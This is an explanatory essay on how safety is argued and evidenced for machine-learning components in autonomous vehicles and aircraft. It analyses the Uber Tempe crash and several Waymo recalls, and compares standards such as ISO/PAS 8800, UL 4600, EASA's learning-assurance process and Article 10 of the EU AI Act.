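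Another response is to write the doubts into the argument. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific reason why a claim might be false. The team must answer it with evidence or leave it visible as a remaining risk. For SMIRK's claim that it misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, an obvious defeater is that the miss rate for one kind of pedestrian might exceed 7%. Answering it would have required a separate miss rate for each kind of pedestrian within that distance, which would have made the problem hard to overlook. Yu and colleagues mention several attempts to get language models to suggest defeaters. Language models could produce a long list with little effort, but someone would still have to check each defeater against the data.

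Leveson suggested trying to show that the system is unsafe. A published safety case makes this much easier for outsiders. Anyone can find the problems with SMIRK because the team published its requirements next to detailed results. If the team had only issued a press release announcing that SMIRK had passed its tests, none of these problems would have been visible.

There is still little public evidence of how well safety cases work in industry. SMIRK, AMLAS-RL and SimLingo all run in simulators, and the wildfire network had not yet flown when its safety case was published. People from the University of York, which created AMLAS, wrote or co-wrote two of the four cases. The university's *Assuring autonomy in space* reports that the wildfire team found the AMLAS documents valuable for talking to customers and building trust.

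## What failures in service reveal about development

Unlike the systems in the published safety cases, driverless cars already carry passengers in several American cities, and investigators and regulators have recorded some of what went wrong. Their documents usually establish what a car did. Tracing that behaviour to a decision in development takes more inference, and some inferences are much better supported than others.

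### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

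The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it sometimes predicted that she would stay still and sometimes that she would continue along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

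The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's developers had added a one-second delay before any emergency response so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. Full braking without the delay would have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 mph, assuming the same brakes as in the earlier emergency braking example.

The car's software gave a pedestrian near a crossing a likely goal, such as reaching the other side, but gave no goal to pedestrians elsewhere. The NTSB investigators were describing this problem when they wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The common summary of the crash, that the car could not recognise pedestrians outside crossings, is broader than their finding. The software could still project those pedestrians' paths from their movement as long as it kept classifying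 them as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

A hazard analysis could have caught this, because people often cross roads away from crossings, and an analyst who asks when a missing brake command is dangerous should soon think of them. A track test with somebody pushing a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road might also have exposed the loss of tracking history. The car's logs support a firm inference about the tracking and the delay, but a much weaker one about the training data. More pictures of people with bicycles might have made the classification more stable, but a tracker that kept its history could have predicted her path even if the system misclassified her.

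Development also only partly explains the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator looking at a phone instead of the road, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software. In this simulation, the car identified Herzberg from 88 metres away and began braking about four seconds before the original moment of impact. The replay is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to avoid the crash, but weaker evidence that the revised software would respond correctly to other people in similar situations, because its developers already knew the test case.

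### A software update and the school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped, then drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form manufacturers use to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

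Waymo's cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the software could calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car would move off to clear the path. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

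The new prediction method may well have done better than the old one when engineers tested it alone. The fault arose from its interaction with an older feature, so retesting the whole car after the change could have caught it. This inference is fairly firm, because Waymo saw the behaviour only after that release and its engineers identified the interaction. One such test would simulate a bus with its arm out and check that the car stays still until the arm goes back in. The filing doesn't specify whether the prediction method was learned, so we can't draw conclusions about training from this failure.

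Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

This casts doubt on the fix, but the fix may still have had an effect. Suppose 40 incidents occurred in the two months before the fix and 60 in the twelve months after it. Most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to 5. To judge the change, investigators need the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus in each period.

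Different faults may also have caused some of the later incidents. The recall covered cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then moved too soon. In an information request during its earlier school-bus investigation, NHTSA asked about any car that passed a bus with its stop arm out, which would include one that never slowed. If many of the later cars never slowed, Waymo may have correctly explained one fault and missed another.

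### Floodwater and an officer out of view

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

The driverless car that entered the flood had detected the water, so more training images of floods would probably not have helped. The car failed in how it responded, so the more relevant development step is writing a requirement for what it must do when it can't tell whether water is passable. The filing supports this inference well, but it doesn't show whether Waymo had no such requirement or had one that the car failed to meet.

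Waymo first narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

One of the two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating its software by 6 November.

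The car may have stopped following the officer's signal once it could no longer see the officer. If so, developers could have caught the problem by specifying how long an instruction remains in force, then testing that requirement with a van passing between the car and the officer. This inference is weak because the published description doesn't establish what the software retained or whether it misread a second signal. To find out, the engineers would need to replay the recording and inspect the car's stored instruction at each moment.

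### Closed freeway lanes

The other November recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had recalled cars earlier that year for driving into freeway construction zones. The table combines the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them |
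| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events | Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November |

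The three cars in the last row entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also cited a car that appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back the vehicles behind them. That car briefly drove on the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering places where people were working.

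Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The recall filed on 19 November covers 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy and its cars were still staying off freeways. The DMV will keep its restriction until the company demonstrates an effective correction.

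Standard lists of operating conditions already include roadworks, so developers didn't need an accident to learn that a freeway car would meet cones. It is more useful to ask why several rounds of correction failed to stop the events. The improvements after April dealt partly with closures that Waymo could know about in advance, but in May the cars drove through gaps between cones. A test that repeated only the Phoenix events would not have covered that behaviour.

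Waymo told NHTSA that in the May events its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. A car that doesn't recognise a coned-off lane may need better training data or labels, but more images of cones won't fix one that recognises the lane and enters it to avoid something else. That car needs a different ranking of hazards. The June software addressed both problems, so outsiders can't tell from it which one mattered more.

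The autumn events are fairly strong evidence that the tests behind the June software didn't cover closed lanes well enough to support an unrestricted return to freeways, but they don't identify the gap. The tests may have omitted some cone layouts, or a later release may have undone part of the improvement. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the October and November events involved both the fifth and sixth generations, so perhaps the correction worked less well on the newer one.

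It's also possible that the June software helped. Nobody has published how many closures the cars passed safely before and after its release. If the cars entered one in 100 of the closures they encountered in May and one in 1,000 in October, the software would have cut the risk per closure by 90% and still left too many incursions.

Twelve of the 13 events in the June filing happened on just two days, which suggests another problem. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at a closure where human drivers would make different ones. A single closure that the software misinterprets can therefore put several cars among road workers in one night. A safety case that multiplies a small probability of error by the number of cars would get the average number of errors right but miss these clusters.

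### Why the overall crash record can still be good

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers in its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, driven through June. Rivers also mentions the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Chance alone can't plausibly explain an 82% difference in injury crashes over so many miles.

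In earlier versions of this analysis, Waymo counted crashes per million miles whether or not its car was at fault. Its researchers calculated the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same areas. They gave more weight to the places where Waymo's cars drove most, and raised the human rate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. Comparing crash rates in the same places is much fairer than using the national average for human drivers, because city streets and country roads have different crash rates.

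Some differences are harder to remove. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking. It is a suitable benchmark for whether replacing average driving reduces injuries, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car might expect a smaller benefit. Waymo can also withdraw its cars when flooding is likely, while some people still drive, so the human miles will include more bad conditions unless the analysts adjust for this. Withdrawing the cars improves safety, but it isn't evidence that they can drive on dangerous roads.

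The aggregate crash rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles they would have 1,080, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about 194. Now suppose that one mile in 100,000 passes through a freeway closure, where the driverless cars crash at 100 times the average human rate. Those 2,700 miles would add about one crash, and the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81.9%. The weakness would barely affect the average passenger, but road workers would bear nearly all of the extra risk.

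A crash count also misses dangerous events that don't end in a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane events in October and November, so even an analysis that included those months would have counted them as ordinary miles. But 11 events without a collision are weak evidence of how dangerous such events are. If they were independent, a collision rate of almost one in four would still be compatible with the data at 95% confidence. The three cars at Burlingame were probably not independent, so the evidence is even weaker.

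A safety case therefore needs rates for particular situations alongside the overall rate. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison is sensible if the company measures violations per encounter with a stopped bus. A per-mile rate would be low for any car that drove mostly where there were no school buses.

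### Hindsight and missing records

Once people know how an accident happened, the test that would have prevented it seems obvious. A fairer check is whether a list written before the accident already included the condition. Khastgir's 2020 taxonomy of operating conditions included roadworks and standing water, and stopping for school buses is a legal duty. The objection that only hindsight makes these conditions obvious is therefore weak, at least as a reason for not considering them at all. It is stronger for the officer who disappeared from view, because that requires a particular sequence of events, and developers could invent thousands of others just as plausible.

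Even when a condition is on the list, testers still have to decide which scenarios to test. The entry "roadworks" doesn't specify a second hazard beside a gap in the cones. To judge whether Waymo's engineers should have thought of this scenario, a reviewer would need their hazard analysis and test plan from before April 2026, including the scenarios they considered and rejected.

Whether a failure enters the public record also depends on whether someone notices it. The school-bus fault led to traffic citations, and Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a video of the car trying to pass the police had spread widely online. A similar mistake on an empty road at night might never become public. Waymo found its first school-bus event through its own monitoring, without a citation, so a company that monitors its cars carefully may file more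 recalls than a careless competitor. Recalls also exclude faults that developers caught before release, so counting them can't show what share of hazards a development process finds.

There is even less public information about training. Waymo left the recall form's cause field blank in the school-bus, flood and June construction-zone filings. It described the behaviour elsewhere on each form, but did not say how many flooded roads or coned-off lanes its training data contained, or how labellers had marked them. Outsiders can therefore only guess whether missing data caused the freeway events. Waymo could test this by training models with and without extra closure scenes.

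Software updates make the record harder to interpret. The 270 million miles came from many versions of Waymo's software, and the school-bus fault appeared in a single release that was in wide use for about two months. A fault that brief hardly affects an average over several years. Miles driven on older versions are evidence about a new release only to the extent that the developers can show what stayed the same. They can also test each release on recordings of past failures and on new variations of them.

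## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

After a failure, a reviewer needs the developers' hazard analyses and test plans. Standards and regulations influence whether developers write these documents, what goes into them, and whether anyone outside the team reads them. Several of the main standards and regulations are voluntary, and others are still drafts.

### Road vehicles

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault, such as low sun hiding a pedestrian from a working camera. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For known hazardous scenarios, developers change the design or restrict the operating domain, then test what remains. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios with methods such as randomised simulation and long test drives. They must also set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate for a given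 type of collision, and decide how much testing would show that the vehicle meets it.

A test fleet's records allow a rough estimate of what share of future unusual events will be of a new kind. Suppose the cars log 2,000 unusual events, and 40 of them are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing method, also used to estimate undiscovered species, suggests that the share will be about 40/2,000, or 2%. The estimate applies only if the cars keep driving in similar places, and it doesn't show how dangerous the new events will be.

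ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It also covers some uses of AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as optimising performance in an engine controller. The older standards still cover hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. Developers refine the resulting safety requirements for the AI system and build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

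Its dataset lifecycle consists of safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. In the safety analysis, much as in the dataset hazard analysis of Abbaspour and colleagues, developers identify possible gaps in the data, their causes, and the safety requirements those gaps could violate. Verification normally means checking something against its requirements, and validation means checking that it suits its purpose. The filtered German stop-sign images would pass verification but fail validation, because the signs were on the wrong side of the road.

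ISO/PAS 8800 also has a section on analysing the AI system's safety from its test results. For SMIRK, such an analysis might have examined why the system missed the construction worker so often. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, not a full international standard, and ISO already lists it for revision.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and an assessment by someone independent of its developers. It lists at length the topics and common mistakes the case has to address, and developers must give reasons for leaving out certain items. They can choose their own engineering methods. They must also define indicators that would reveal, once the product is in service, if a claim in the case stopped being true. For example, if a safety case assumed that cars almost never enter closed lanes, the developer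 would have to count how often they do.

### One requirement under ISO/PAS 8800

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, applies the specification to the same stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues used to explain AMLAS. The requirements are nearly identical, so a team that has followed AMLAS already has much of what ISO/PAS 8800 requires. The table traces the requirement to detect signs in fog.

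| Phase | What ISO/PAS 8800 requires | What the example contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Links to the vehicle's safety requirements or to known causes of error, and a definition of the possible inputs | Detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, a description of roads and weather, and a description of the image format |
| Design | Reasons why the chosen technology can meet the requirements | A YOLO detector, with a mean average precision of at least 0.90 at every level of fog |
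| Data | Data requirements linked to the safety requirements, and an analysis of possible gaps | Images for each viable combination of conditions, some with fog added by simple formulas |
| Verification | Tests with pass and fail criteria | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 |
| Feedback | A report to the vehicle's engineers of any inputs for which the system fails its requirements | A suggestion that the car might operate only up to a certain level of fog |

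The feedback step is valuable because the vehicle's engineers can keep the car off a foggy road and the detector team can't. The engineers first have to convert a haze level of 0.5 into a visibility distance that the car can measure.

The fog result may be circular. The team used a mathematical model to add fog to the development data and a formula for haze to test the finished detector. If the two are similar, the test used much the same artificial fog as the development data. Real foggy images would be a better test, but the requirements that Hawkins lists do not rule out relying on artificial ones.

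Two other weaknesses remain despite the paperwork. According to a footnote, the images should reflect where the camera is mounted on the car, but the team's evidence covers only the camera's performance and resolution. The requirement on false alarms is also badly worded: where there is no sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this allows false detections in up to 99% of frames. The intended limit is presumably 1%, as in the version by Paterson and colleagues. Each requirement is linked to the one above it, as ISO/PAS 8800 requires, but the link doesn't show that the requirement is worded correctly.

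### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of conventional aviation software as a V, with increasingly detailed requirements down one side and tests of increasingly large parts of the system up the other. In issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA turns the V into a W for learned components. The first half of the W covers data, training and tests of the trained model. The second half covers installing the model on the aircraft's computer and testing the installed version. EASA calls this process learning assurance. Issue 2 covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

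Suppose a manufacturer wants a network that finds the runway in camera images to help pilots land. The manufacturer starts with **data requirements**. Engineers translate the aircraft's operating conditions into conditions for the network, such as brightness and blur from vibration. They then specify the data's accuracy, resolution, origin, labels, completeness and representativeness, and how independent the datasets must be. Subject experts review the operating conditions and their ranges. The team collects and labels the data and divides it into training, validation and test sets. The test set serves the same purpose as what AMLAS calls verification data.

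The team can check completeness by dividing each condition into ranges and counting the examples in every combination of ranges. EASA expects most such assessments to need extensive expert judgement. For independence, it says that the test set should share no data point with the training and validation sets. This check is too weak, because two consecutive frames from one landing count as different data points. To avoid the kind of leakage found in nuScenes, the manufacturer should also separate its data by airport, unless the system will serve only the airports in its training data.

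Before **learning** starts, the team documents the type of model, the loss function and its link to the performance measures, and the acceptable level for each measure. It must also provide a generalisation bound. One formula in the concept paper, for the gap between error rates in development and in service, is

gap < √( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the family of models, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. If d is 10,000 and δ is 5%, a million examples give a bound of about 23 percentage points. Reducing the bound to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests getting a bound from a large test set instead.

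**Verification of the trained model** uses the test set. The team also has to check that the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that small changes to the data or a new random seed produce a similar model, and that the trained model is stable, meaning that a little sensor noise barely changes its output. The first check would reveal detectors that have equal scores but miss different people. Further tests cover snow, fog, inputs from outside the operating domain, and inputs designed to cause errors. EASA considers formal proofs promising here but limited to small regions around particular inputs.

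The tests must cover every pair of operating conditions, but they can still miss combinations of three, like those missing from the stop-sign data. If the team changes the data or the training after a poor result, it may need a new test set.

**Verification of the implementation** is necessary because engineers change the model before installing it on the aircraft. They remove the parts that only training needs, and may switch to simpler arithmetic. They then run the same test set on the installed version and explain any difference in the results. They test the component on its target computer, and again with the real sensors connected. The concept paper notes that existing aviation guidance for hardware doesn't cover the peculiarities of graphics processors, on which many neural networks run. Finally, the team checks whether the test data covered the whole operating domain and whether every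 requirement had a valid test.

The process is harder to follow when a manufacturer buys a finished model. The manufacturer can rely on the supplier's documents for much of the evidence about training, but must meet the same objectives itself where those documents fall short. That may be impossible for a large pretrained model whose supplier doesn't disclose the training data. EASA does not currently accept systems that continue learning in service.

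### Aviation rules still in progress

EASA is now turning its concept paper, which is guidance, into rules. The plan for this work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the rules on issue 2 of the paper. The first proposal, from November 2025, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers systems that learn from data and assist or work with people, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Comments were due in February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to write the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation.

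EASA (2026) has also consulted on issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August, and its consultation page still lists the issue as a proposal. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and knowledge), and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent.

An industry committee has been writing a separate standard since 2019, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee described a draft in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American aviation regulator. By then, a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

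The first issue will cover only supervised learning that finishes before the model enters service. It leaves out information security and human factors. A later issue will deal with reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE expects to finish a study of what that would require by the end of June 2027.

The draft also excludes functions whose failure would be too dangerous. Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Developers can use the draft only up to level C. A network that suggests radio frequencies might qualify, but one that lands an airliner without a pilot would not. The committee set this limit because new technology brings uncertainty. Developers of functions at levels A and B will therefore have no industry standard to follow even after ED-324 appears.

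### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to document where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, state their assumptions, and look for gaps and for biases that could affect health and safety. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system. If the Act applied in Britain, a detector trained in Germany would need some evidence that its data suited British roads.

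The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). One reason for the delay is that the European standards developers could follow to show compliance were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared as of October 2026.

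Article 10 will not apply directly to the safety components of cars or aircraft, even in 2028, because the Act lists vehicle and aviation law in Section B of Annex I. Instead, lawmakers have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. EASA's November 2025 proposal does this for aviation. Carmakers will face similar duties only once the EU adds them to its vehicle approval rules.

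Many robots now fall under the same arrangement. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus moved machinery law to Section B to avoid overlapping rules.

### What each document covers

The table compares the kinds of evidence. "Requires" is loose for the EASA concept paper and the ED-324 draft, since neither is binding.

| Document | Requires | Permits | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
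| ISO 21448 | Analysis of hazards without faults; tests of known scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Simulation, track tests and road tests in different proportions | Malfunctions, which ISO 26262 covers |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Dataset safety analysis, linked requirements, tests and a safety argument | Formal proofs; arguments that combine numbers with expert reasoning | Hazard analysis of the whole vehicle |
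| UL 4600 | A safety case, independent assessment and indicators for use in service | Any engineering method that the developer can justify | A maximum crash rate |
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Data requirements, generalisation bounds, and tests before and after installation | Synthetic data and formal proofs | Reinforcement learning and learning in service |
| ED-324 draft | Hazard assessment, and requirements for performance and data quality | Less evidence where a failure matters less | Reinforcement learning, security, human factors, and levels A and B |
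| AI Act, Article 10 | Records of data governance, suitable data, and checks for bias and gaps | Data errors that developers could not reasonably remove | Model performance and hazard analysis, which other articles cover |

All the documents except Article 10 require some test or performance evidence, and none requires a formal proof. Experiments that compare training methods are almost absent. The EASA process requires the team to record its training choices and results, but a team can do this without training a second model to check whether a choice helped.

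### Is process evidence a weak proxy for safety?

Much of this evidence concerns how developers worked. Critics object that a careful process can still produce a dangerous product. SMIRK supports this objection because its team followed AMLAS in full but passed a system that had failed its written requirements.

The value of process evidence depends on how much more often good products pass a process audit than bad ones. Suppose half of all detectors are safe enough, and an audit passes 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the rest. A detector that passes has only a 61% chance of being safe enough, up from 50% before the audit. If the audit passed just 20% of the unsafe ones, the chance would be 83%. Nobody has published these pass rates for ISO/PAS 8800 or learning assurance. Researchers could estimate them by asking several teams to build the same detector, scoring how well each team followed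 the process, and comparing those scores with the detectors' miss rates on hidden test data.

The main argument for process evidence is that testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates, as Butler and Finelli showed. Airliner certification already relies on process evidence for this reason. Engineers calculate the probability of random hardware failures but not of software design mistakes. For software, they follow a stricter process when a mistake would do more harm. SAE International and EUROCAE want to keep this system and add only what machine learning needs. The limits of testing are a sensible reason to use process evidence, but they don't show that the process works as well for learned components, which lose the links from requirements to code.

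Process evidence is more convincing when it supports a test result. If a safety case contains only records of how the team split its data and chose its model, a reviewer can learn little from it about how often a detector misses people. Without those records, though, the reviewer can't tell whether to believe the measured miss rate.

### Why the documents set so few numbers

ISO/PAS 8800 discusses how to choose metrics and thresholds but doesn't set a general level of acceptable risk. ISO explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for it to write detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. EASA likewise lets the company applying for approval set acceptable levels of stability and robustness, because these levels generally depend on the use.

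This reasoning is sound for individual components. A limit of one false stop sign per 100 frames would allow 18 a minute with a camera that takes 30 frames a second, but only six with one that takes ten. So any single limit would be too strict for some cars and too lenient for others.

The reasoning is weaker for a whole vehicle, since crashes harm people on the road whatever technology caused them. A regulator could set a maximum rate of serious injuries per mile without knowing anything about cameras or trackers, but it is difficult to show before deployment that a vehicle will stay within that limit.

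The lack of numbers matters because SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". They also say that a deployed model, like other software, is either correct or incorrect. A detector that misses 4% of frames can count as correct only if somebody has decided that 4% is acceptable. If the developer makes that decision alone, it can set a threshold lenient enough for a poor detector to count as correct.

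A standard could reduce this risk without setting the limits itself, by requiring developers to fix their limits and the number of tests before seeing results and to have someone independent approve both. A system would pass only if the confidence bound met the limit in every important condition. Under these rules, the delivery vehicle trained by reinforcement learning would have failed its test on random missions, and SMIRK's team could not have judged repeated misses against a looser limit than the written one.
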